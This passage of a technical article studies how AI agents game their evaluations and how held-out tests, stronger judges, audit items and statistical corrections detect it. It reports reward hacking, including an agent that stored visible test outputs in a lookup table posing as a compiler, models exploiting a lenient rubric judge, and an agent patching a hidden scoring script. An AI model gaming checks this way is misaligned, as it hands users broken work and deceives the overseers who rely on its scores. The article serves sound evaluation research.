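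Write the visible score as $V = q + a$ and the held-out score as $H = q + b$, where $q$ is quality and $a$ and $b$ are the errors of the two measures. If both use the same scale and $\Delta$ stands for the change since the start, then

$$\Delta V - \Delta H = \Delta a - \Delta b .$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out quality, so real improvement doesn't change the difference. Suppose the support agent's judge score rises by 6 points and a held-out judge's score falls by 2. The difference between the judges' errors has changed by 8 points, and if tuning didn't affect the held-out judge's error, it inflated the first judge's score by all 8. However, an exploit that fools both judges equally raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference doesn't reveal it. A difference can also appear without any exploit, because an agent that has improved at handling refunds will gain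 little on a check about passwords. The held-out check therefore has to measure the same quality in a way that the same exploits don't satisfy.

### Hidden tests for coding agents

Held-out checks are convenient to try in programming, because researchers can give an agent one set of tests to work with and keep another for afterwards. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint their earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which counted how often visible gains fail to carry over to held-out checks. Half of that study concerned GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then timed a full training job that used the kernel. In the other half, agents worked on ten contest problems such as scheduling and packing. They saw their scores on a few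 test cases, and the researchers scored the finished programs on the complete hidden set.

An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the contest ones, with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the kernels, a related figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper's abstract calls this figure the rate of reward hacking, while the main text describes it as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one. Under either description, the gap between visible and real success grew as the agents kept working.

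The 73.8% includes some legitimate optimisations. If a kernel takes up 2% of a training job's running time, doubling its speed makes the whole job only 1% faster, and measurement noise can easily hide a gain that small. The study's rule would then count the optimisation as hacking. The figure is better read as the share of optimisations that showed a visible gain but no measurable benefit, which whoever pays for them would still want to know.

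In some runs the model reviewed its own history for signs of gaming, but this was a poor substitute for the hidden tests. When each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, hacking on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but with a 10% or 20% chance it stayed around 80%. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work when 10% and 20% don't, so chance may explain much of the drop. Reviewing after every visible improvement lowered hacking on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on contest tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%.

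In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues repeated the kernel test with some allowance for noise. They counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and then either crashed in a real training job or kept less than half of its speedup there. Their starting agent failed this test in 55% of 38 pairings of a kernel with a training job. They then let a second agent rewrite the first one's code for eight days, keeping the rewrites that scored best on hidden data from other kinds of task. The final version failed in 32% of the pairings, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

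That is a fall from 21 pairings to 12, and the human-built agent's 15 is too close to 12 to distinguish the two. The researchers can't say which rewrites were responsible. One possible, mundane cause is that the final agent adds to every code-writing prompt a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score.

SpecBench is a separate benchmark with 30 larger tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden query may need all three. The specification requires these combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so a correct program has the same pass rate on both.

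Every model came close to a perfect visible score, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though the fit is loose ($R^2 = 0.21$).

The worst case was a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and had its own "compiler" look up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the lookup program.

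Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The customer gets a broken program in both cases, so a monitor should react to both, but the size of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates doesn't show whether the agent meant to exploit the tests. A compiler that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap isn't evidence of quality.

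Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a well-known collection of over 900 test programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all of its failures were on tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid code. The developers' check had not covered this because the well-known collection contains only valid programs.

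The real gap was probably larger than 14.5 points. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the same collection that the developers had used, so tests hidden from one agent may have been familiar to another. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or two thirds, and the gap was 31 points.

One response to a large gap is to show the agent more of the difficult tests. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. More informative tests help an agent that could do the work but hadn't been told to, and help less when the agent finds the combinations too hard.

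### A better judge with the same rubric

Most tasks have no test suite, so the usual held-out check is a judge more accurate than the one that supplies the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on medical and science questions. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a judge model supplied the reward by applying a rubric to each answer. Some runs used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same criteria, but its grades were never used as the reward.

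Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the better judge agreed on 92% in both fields. In science, the weaker judge wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria, an error that training can exploit, and wrongly rejected only 4.4%.

The researchers tracked exploitation at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge credited now and had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

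$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}} .$$

With the weaker judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, while the panel's score levelled off. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is exploiting the judge more often. Suppose that in an early interval the judge grants 60 deserved new credits and 40 undeserved ones of equal weight, a rate of 40%. Later the model has less left to learn and earns 20 deserved credits and another 40 undeserved ones. The rate is now 67%, although the number of undeserved credits per interval hasn't changed. A judge that makes random mistakes will also produce some undeserved new credits without any training, so a rate of 15% doesn't prove gaming.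 Anyone using this statistic should plot both counts next to the ratio.

Here, other evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the better judge was still improving at the end of training.

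Three frontier models are expensive to consult at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. It needs only the model in training and the rubrics:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to those answers with the rubric in view.
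3. Compute the same average for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

The result is normally negative, because the answers are less likely without the rubric that prompted them. Suppose the averages are −0.60 with the rubric and −0.75 without it, a gap of −0.15. If training teaches the model to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the model instead learns tricks that raise the judge's scores, its ordinary answers stop getting closer to the ones it would write with the rubric, and the gap stops shrinking or widens again.

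In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very near it. The gap is therefore a promising stopping signal, though two curves that both rise and flatten will correlate highly almost regardless of what drives them. The agreement between the peaks is more persuasive, but it comes from one training run per setting, plus runs with two larger models that showed the same pattern. A team monitoring a live run could also identify the peak only after passing it.

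The panel and the self-internalization gap both depend on the rubric. To find out what the rubric left out, the researchers had the panel's three models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. They used the medical model trained with the better judge, the run in which exploitation had looked mild. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

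On a seven-point scale, judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depends on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be wrong or bloated.

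No human evaluation shows which set of judges was right, and models judging without a rubric have their own biases. Still, HealthBench, an outside benchmark, did not detect whatever the judges without a rubric disliked. Its scores rose throughout this run, and about three quarters of the weight in its criteria also rewards content for being present. A stronger judge reveals mistakes in applying the rubric, but a company needs some judgments made without the rubric to catch mistakes in the rubric itself.

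### Audit questions inside a school exam

Education researchers faced this problem decades earlier. When schools' reputations or funding depend on an exam, teachers may drill the topics and question styles that appear most often, and scores can rise faster than learning. Researchers usually detect this *score inflation* by comparing exam results with results from a separate test that carries no consequences for schools, which in the United States is often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

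Koretz and Béguin (2010) list the drawbacks of a separate test in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. NAEP covers only three school grades and doesn't run every year. It may test different material on a different scale, and pupils who know the result doesn't matter may not try. Koretz and Béguin propose placing audit questions inside the exam, where pupils have the same reason to do well on them as on the other questions.

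An audit question tests something pupils should know in a way that drilling hasn't prepared them for, either by covering a neglected topic or by presenting a familiar one differently. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem tend to use triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 or 5, 12 and 13, because the answers are whole numbers. One test-preparation book told pupils to memorise those ratios. An audit question could use a triangle whose answer isn't a whole number and allow a calculator. Pupils who know only the ratios should then do worse, while those who know the theorem should do about as well as before.

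When to add the audit questions is a harder choice than it seems. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs:

| Design | When audit questions appear | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | From the first year, unchanged | Records the starting difference between audit and ordinary questions | Nobody knows yet what teachers will drill, and teachers may learn the audit questions |
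| Rotating blocks | All in the first year, then one block a year | Records the starting difference and is harder to drill | Still written before anyone has seen the drilling |
| Late block | After the exam has run for some years | Can target the drilling that teachers actually do | Starting difference unknown |
| Early and late blocks | Some from the first year, more later | Early questions can tie later ones to the original scale | Takes up exam time, and the early questions must stay undrilled |
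| Outside calibration | Later, with pupils elsewhere answering both kinds of question | Targets known drilling and estimates the starting difference | Expensive, and the outside pupils may not try |

The starting difference matters for the same reason as the initial gap $g_0$ between a judge and human graders. If pupils correctly answer 70% of ordinary questions and 55% of audit questions, the audit questions may simply be harder.

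Exam boards normally estimate difficulty by repeating some questions from year to year, but this method becomes unreliable when teachers drill pupils on the repeated questions. Suppose drilling alone raises pupils' success on these questions from 60% to 70%. The board concludes that pupils have improved. When they then do badly on new audit questions, the board's model rates those questions as difficult, so the audit fails to reveal that the earlier scores were inflated.

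With a late block, researchers can still compare groups. Suppose pupils under heavy pressure to improve answer 70% of ordinary questions and 52% of audit questions correctly, while other pupils answer 74% and 62%. The gaps between ordinary and audit scores are 18 and 12 points. Harder audit questions would widen the gap for both groups, so the first group's extra 6 points suggest that its ordinary scores are inflated.

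Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried this in three pilot studies with New York State's mathematics exams in grades 4, 7 and 8. They already knew that scores were inflated, because the state's eighth-grade scores had risen nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores over a similar period. In the first study, they placed audit questions in a trial exam given to small samples of pupils. In the second, they put up to four audit questions in each version of the real exam. In the third, they used questions that the state itself had added on previously untested topics.

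The most important comparison involved pupils who had scored up to three points below the pass mark the year before. Schools had the most to gain from drilling these pupils. In grade 4, the difference in performance between ordinary and audit questions was larger for this group on all seven exam versions that passed a reliability screen, with $p < 0.001$ on six of them. In the third study, which had the most statistical power, the difference was also larger for poorer fourth-graders, though this effect was about a third as large.

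The audits worked less well in the other grades. Most of the grade 7 audit questions were barely harder than ordinary ones, which suggests that they didn't work as audits. The researchers had deliberately changed little besides the feature that teachers might drill, and they may have changed too little. Several grade 8 questions also failed and had to be replaced. In one grade of the third study, the ordinary exam seems to have become less predictable, leaving little for the audit questions to detect. A null result from an audit therefore has at least two possible explanations. There may be no inflation, or the questions may be unable to detect it.

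With so few audit questions, individual pupils' results were extremely noisy. The reliability screen required only that more than about 5% of the variation between pupils be signal, so the method is useful for studying thousands of pupils but almost useless for judging one. The grade 4 result also depends on the assumption that harder questions widen the difference equally for every group. That may not hold, since pupils who answer nearly everything correctly have little room to show a difference. The consistency across versions is good evidence that the differences were real, but somewhat weaker evidence that drilling caused all of them.

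### How a held-out check wears out

Teachers who learn the audit questions can drill students on them. A held-out check can also lose value when nobody sees its contents, because its results carry information and people act on those results.

Suppose the support company tries 100 new prompts for its agent and scores each on a hidden set of conversations, with a standard error of one point. Even if all 100 are equally good, the highest score will be about 2.5 points above the true value on average. The company adopts that prompt and reports a gain of 2.5 points on held-out data. Although nobody trained on the hidden conversations, the company used them to select the prompt, so the prompt's score on them is no longer a fair estimate of its quality.

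The eight-day experiment by Srikanth and colleagues used hidden scores in this way. The agent being rewritten never saw the scores, but the selection procedure used them to choose between rewrites over a run of 100 versions. The researchers therefore tested the results on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in selection. The version from step 47 beat the original on all four. Two later rewrites raised the hidden score again, but the final version was clearly better than the step-47 version on only one outside benchmark and about level on the others. Real gains may have become harder to find, but the same pattern would appear if repeated use had begun to make the hidden score less reliable.

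The hidden scores were not entirely out of the agent's reach either. One scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent contained a patch that stopped this. That was a real repair, but an agent able to repair a hidden check could also weaken it. (Agents that actively look for the check are a further problem.)

The safest remedy is a new held-out set for each decision, which quickly becomes expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, offer a way to use one set many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can examine a training set freely and can only ask questions about the held-out set, such as how accurate a given classifier is. For each question, the program does the following:

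1. It computes the answer on the training set.
2. It computes the answer on the held-out set and keeps it private.
3. It compares the difference between the two answers with a threshold $T$ plus random noise.
4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training answer.
5. If the difference is above it, the program returns the held-out answer plus fresh noise, deducts one from a fixed budget and redraws the threshold's noise.
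6. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Suppose the company splits 2,000 old customer questions at random into a training half and a held-out half, and sets $T$ to 4 percentage points and the budget to 50. The first prompt succeeds on 84% of the training questions and 82% of the held-out ones. The difference of 2 points is under the threshold, so the program returns the training result, 84%, and the company learns only that the held-out result is roughly the same. A second prompt succeeds on 91% of the training questions and 83% of the held-out ones. The difference of 8 points exceeds the noisy threshold of, say, 4.7, so the program returns 83% plus noise, perhaps 82.4%, and the budget has 49 such answers left.

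The noise stops the company from extracting the held-out data. With exact scores, it could submit two prompts that behave differently on a single question and work out from the change in score which one got that question right. Repeating this often enough would amount to reading the held-out set. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Dwork and colleagues prove that the held-out set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of queries and roughly with the square root of the budget. The company can therefore make many queries without needing a much larger held-out set, as long as few of them uncover a large difference.

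The researchers demonstrated the problem with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, with a strength of at least 0.01, and combined up to 500 of them by vote to predict the label. The resulting classifier scored about 63% on both the training and held-out sets, but 50% on fresh data.

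A short calculation explains the 63%. With 10,000 examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.01. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, will have correlations stronger than 0.01 in the same direction on both sets, with an average of about 0.015. The sum of 500 such votes favours the right label by an average of $500 \times 0.015 = 7.5$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$. A normal variable whose mean is a third of a standard deviation above zero is positive about 63% of the time. Checking each attribute against the held-out set leaked a little information about that set, and together the 500 leaks raised the measured accuracy 13 points above its true value of 50%.

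When the same analyst used Thresholdout, with $T = 0.04$ and noise of about 0.01, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. An attribute's correlations on the two sets nearly always differed by less than 0.04, so the program kept returning training values and the analyst learned almost nothing about the held-out set. The analyst still built a worthless classifier, which by the same arithmetic would score about 70% on the training set. But the analyst had not fitted it to the held-out set, so its accuracies on the two sets differed by more than the threshold, and the program answered the final question with the held-out accuracy. In a second experiment with 20 truly predictive attributes, the analyst could still find a real signal through Thresholdout.

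The protection covers overfitting to a particular sample, where a classifier or prompt happens to suit these 1,000 questions and would do worse on another 1,000 of the same kind. Thresholdout detects this by applying the same measure to two samples from the same source and comparing the results. If the measure is wrong, it is wrong in the same way on both samples. Suppose the support agent learns to promise refunds that it can't deliver, and the automated judge gives those promises high scores. Scores rise on both halves, the difference between them stays small, and Thresholdout returns the inflated training score however many times the company queries it.

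Protecting a test set more strictly can't reveal failures that the set doesn't test for. The compiler's developers could have protected their 900 valid programs with Thresholdout and still never learned that the compiler accepted invalid ones. Likewise, new medical questions with the same kind of rubric would not have shown that answers were becoming less accurate. Finding such failures takes new kinds of test case, such as invalid programs or questions on neglected topics, or people who read ordinary outputs without a checklist.

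## Estimating quality from a small number of human grades

The support company's *graded sample*, the 50 random conversations that people grade each day, measures quality directly but imprecisely. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 50 has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{50} = 2.8$, so a real fall of three points is hard to distinguish from random daily variation. The judge scores all 1,000 conversations, so its mean is precise, but by day 60 it is nine points too high. A statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* uses the grades to correct the judge's mean.

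### Correcting the judge's mean

Let $x_i$ be the judge's score for conversation $i$ and $y_i$ the human grade. With $N$ conversations and a graded sample $S$ of size $n$, the estimate that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference* is essentially

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} (y_j - x_j).$$

The first term is the judge's mean score over all conversations. The second is a correction, the average of the human grade minus the judge's score. Their expected values are $\hat J_t$ and $J_t - \hat J_t$, so the expected value of their sum is the true quality $J_t$, however bad the judge is. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

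When people grade only a small share of the conversations, the two terms are nearly independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma_x^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-x}^2}{n}.$$

The first part is small because $N$ is large. The second depends on how much the residuals $y - x$ vary, not on their average. If a judge scored every conversation exactly nine points too high, all the residuals would be −9 and one human grade would give the exact correction.

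Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for the residuals and 17.3 for the judge's scores. The standard error of the combined estimate is $\sqrt{300/1000 + 100/50} = 1.5$, compared with 2.8 for the grades alone. To reach 1.5 without the judge, the company would need about 174 grades a day.

The correction averages $J_t - \hat J_t = -g_t$, so it also directly measures the gap, with the sign reversed. On day 60 the judge's mean is 86 and the correction is −9, so estimated quality is 77. The correction's standard error is $10/\sqrt{50} = 1.4$, so −9 is more than six standard errors from zero.

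The fall in quality is much harder to see in the same data. A three-point fall is only two standard errors of the combined estimate, even if the company knows the starting quality exactly. The gap will therefore become obvious well before the decline does, but the gap can also grow while quality rises. Pooling a week of grades lowers the standard error of the quality estimate to about 0.6, which makes a three-point fall clear, though a weekly average describes the agent as it was about three days earlier.

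Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on problems such as classifying galaxies and estimating deforestation from satellite images. In every application, confidence intervals that treated the predictions as true did not contain the correct value. Establishing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images with the combined method, compared with 449 using labels alone. For a census question about income and health insurance, the reduction was smaller, from 6,653 labels to 5,569.

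### How many grades a judge can save

A bad judge can make the estimate worse than grades alone. If the judge's scores had the same spread as before but no relation to the human grades, the residuals would have a variance of $400 + 300 = 700$ and the standard error would be 3.8. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} (y_j - \lambda x_j).$$

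The terms in $\lambda$ cancel on average, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\sigma_x^2$, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and grades. A useless judge gets a weight near zero. The squared correlation is approximately the share of grades that the judge saves, which is 75% in the support company's case. If tuning the agent weakens the correlation, the estimate becomes less precise but remains centred on the true quality. This is a large advantage over an alarm on the correlation itself, which can respond to harmless changes.

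*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the approach on six sets of human-graded machine translations, to compare two translation systems. The 95% intervals from one language-model judge, without correction, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone. Using different source texts for the two systems raised the average variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. A company comparing two versions of an agent should therefore give both versions the same customer questions where it can.

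In simulations with small graded samples and heavy-tailed scores, the standard test raised too many false alarms, partly because it estimated the variances from so few grades. Gao, Sicilia and Shi recommend a permutation test in such cases, although that test assumes that the differences in scores are symmetric around their mean.

The number of human labels a judge can save also depends on how accurate it is compared with the agent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for right-or-wrong grades, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed, whichever unbiased method is used to correct the judge.

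A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can save only a limited share of the human labels, because it often rejects correct answers when its own are wrong. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and passes the model if their answers match. Suppose also that each is right 90% of the time, independently, and that they never give the same wrong answer. The judge then passes 81% of answers, although 90% are correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.47, so it can save at most 47% of the labels. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, judges saved more than half the labels only when a leading model graded substantially weaker ones. If the same limit applied to the support company's 100-point grades, the standard error would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

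Teams often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, but the agreement rate is a poor guide to the judge's bias or to how many human grades it saves. With 85% agreement, a judge's average can still be 15 percentage points too high or too low. For yes-or-no grades, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the residual variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias. Suppose the support agent solves 80% of customers' problems, and the judge passes 95% of the solved cases and 60% of the unsolved ones. The judge then passes 88% of all cases and agrees with people on 84%. The residual variance is $0.16 - 0.08^2 = 0.154$, while the variance of the human grades is 0.16, so the unweighted method saves almost no human grades. The best weight would save about 18% of them.

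### Monitoring the estimate over time

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. The method averages a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, over all steps since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this running average exceeds an upper bound on the loss before deployment by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound holds at all steps at once, so it can be checked repeatedly.

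At each step the monitor receives a few true labels and a larger batch of unlabelled cases, which another model labels. It chooses how much weight to give that model using only the previous 60 steps, because using the current labels could bias the estimate.

In the experiments, each step had one true label and fifteen model-generated ones. In the first task, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures. The true running loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor, which used both kinds of label, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no true labels never did. In the second task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its loss passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and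 the monitor using only true labels did so at about step 530.

The combined monitor therefore shortened the delay by 20% in one task and 12% in the other. Alarms came earlier with better labelling models. In the question task, the average alarm time fell from step 509 with the weakest of five models to step 450 with the strongest. But with full weight on the labelling model, a single step's estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, which loosens the bound. Unless the labelling model is good enough to make up for this, the combined monitor can be slower than one that doesn't use it.

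Both monitors were slow partly because a running average dilutes recent decline. By day 60, the support agent's quality has fallen by three points, but its average since day 0 has fallen by only 1.5. The experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay detection further.

Zhang and colleagues did not train the monitored models against the labelling model, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about an agent that has learned to exploit its judge. The theoretical limit on false alarms is more reassuring because it requires no assumption about the labelling model. It does require at least one true label per step, losses within a known range, and independent draws from each step's cases. If the company used yesterday's grades to tune today's agent, it would break the independence assumption and make the grades part of what it optimises.

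### Monitoring without grades

In medical diagnosis and credit scoring, the true outcome may arrive long after the prediction. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with a second model that estimates the first one's errors:

1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict how wrong the first model will be on a given case.
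2. On other labelled data, choose one cut-off for high actual error and another for high predicted error. The second cut-off should flag as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
3. After deployment, track the share of flagged cases and raise an alarm if it increases by more than chance and a set tolerance allow.

The error predictor can be poor at estimating the size of errors as long as it can separate large ones from small ones. Across four tabular datasets, the predictors explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The method still caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% false alarms. In a harder test on census data from different states and years, the method caught 48% of harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false.

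The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags are no more common after deployment than in the calibration data. That assumption held in about half of the shifts Amoukou and colleagues examined, and where it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point.

These results come from ordinary drift, such as a change in the population. Optimisation against a judge can defeat the method even when the assumption holds. To see why, split the bad conversations into those that the error predictor flags and those it misses:

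$$P(\text{bad}) = P(\text{bad, flagged}) + P(\text{bad, not flagged}).$$

The method drops the last term, because without labels it cannot measure it. Leaving it out makes false alarms less likely and does little harm if the two terms rise together. With invented figures for the support agent:

| Share of conversations | Calibration | After ordinary drift | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 7% | 14% | 4% |
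| Bad, not flagged | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| Good, flagged | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **All flagged** | **8%** | **15%** | **5%** |
| **All bad** | **10%** | **20%** | **20%** |

Under ordinary drift, the agent gets more of the conversations it has always handled badly, and the flags nearly double. Tuning removes the bad conversations that the judge scores low and leaves those it scores high. If the error predictor was trained on the same earlier grades as the judge, it probably relies on similar cues and so misses the bad conversations that remain. Bad conversations double while the flags fall. False flags stay at 1%, so the assumption and the limit on false alarms still hold, but that limit doesn't prevent missed alarms.

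People grading 50 random conversations a day would find about ten bad ones instead of five, whether or not the predictor had flagged them. Over a week that is about 70 instead of 35, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Choosing what to grade and when

The correction works only if the graded conversations represent all the others. Suppose graders read only conversations that ended in a complaint, and the judge overrates those by 20 points. The company would apply a correction of −20 to every conversation and estimate quality at 66 instead of 77. Skipping long or confusing transcripts can introduce the same kind of bias. A program should choose conversations at random from the complete list, including those that customers abandoned. It should choose them only after they have ended, so that the agent can't tell in advance which ones people will grade and handle those differently.

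The company can deliberately grade some groups more often, provided it knows by how much. Suppose 70% of conversations are simple, and the judge overrates simple conversations by 3 points and complex ones by 23. The right correction is $-(0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23) = -9$. If people grade 25 of each kind, the plain average of the residuals is −13. Weighting the two groups by their actual shares gives the correct −9, and the company still learns more about complex conversations than it would by grading the groups in proportion to their shares.

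Delayed outcomes cause a different bias. The best measure of support quality might be whether the customer's problem is still fixed after 30 days, but on day 60 that outcome exists only for conversations up to day 30. On day 30, the judge was overrating the agent by 4.5 points. Subtracting 4.5 from the current mean of 86 gives 81.5, which is still 4.5 points too high because the judge now overrates the agent by 9 points.

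Old labels can correct new predictions under stronger assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in images from 2014 with the help of labels from 2013, although plankton made up a different share of the images in the two years. They assumed that the classifier's error rates for plankton and for other matter had stayed the same, and their interval contained the true count. For the yes-or-no version of the support agent, suppose the old labels show that the judge passes 95% of solved cases and 40% of unsolved ones. If it now passes 88% of all cases, the share solved, $\theta$, satisfies

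$$0.95\,\theta + 0.40\,(1 - \theta) = 0.88,$$

which gives $\theta = 87\%$. But if tuning has taught the agent to make unsolved cases look better, so that the judge now passes 60% of them, the true share is 80%. The company therefore needs some prompt grades from current conversations and can use the delayed outcomes later to check them.

### Graders as a second proxy

Human grades may not measure quality even when they arrive promptly and cover a random sample. If each grade equals quality plus an error $h$, the correction removes the judge's error and leaves the average of $h$ in the estimate. Mistakes that graders share bias the estimate, while random ones average out and only increase its standard error. For example, if graders overrate the agent's confident but false refund promises enough to raise the mean grade by four points, an estimate of 77 means that quality is 73.

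Judges often share human graders' mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that a judge trained on human evaluations inherits the evaluators' biases. An agent tuned to score well with the judge may then get high human grades for the same bad reasons. When that happens, the correction computed from the human grades stays small because those grades are close to the judge's scores.

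The best-known evidence that metrics improve while quality falls is weak. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward based on human judgements. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program. After training, their approval rate for the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 24 points for one set of question-answering models and 18 points for the programs.

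In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The increases therefore cannot be used to estimate how much normal training misleads graders. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people misjudged outputs before this training, when flaws in the reward could not have affected the results. People were wrong 41% to 43% of the time on the question-answering tasks, where guessing would give 50%, and 31% of the time on programming. Hurried graders can therefore be a poor standard even when no model has been optimised against their grades.

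Some reference grades come from models rather than people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluates judges of code quality against 54 graded items. It reports that experts graded only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39. If a company used such labels in its correction, it would mostly measure how far its judge differs from another model.

One remedy is to apply the correction twice. Experts with enough time, and with access to refund records, reassess a random part of the graded sample, and the estimate becomes

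$$\text{judge's mean} + \text{mean}(\text{grade} - \text{judge}) + \text{mean}(\text{expert} - \text{grade}).$$

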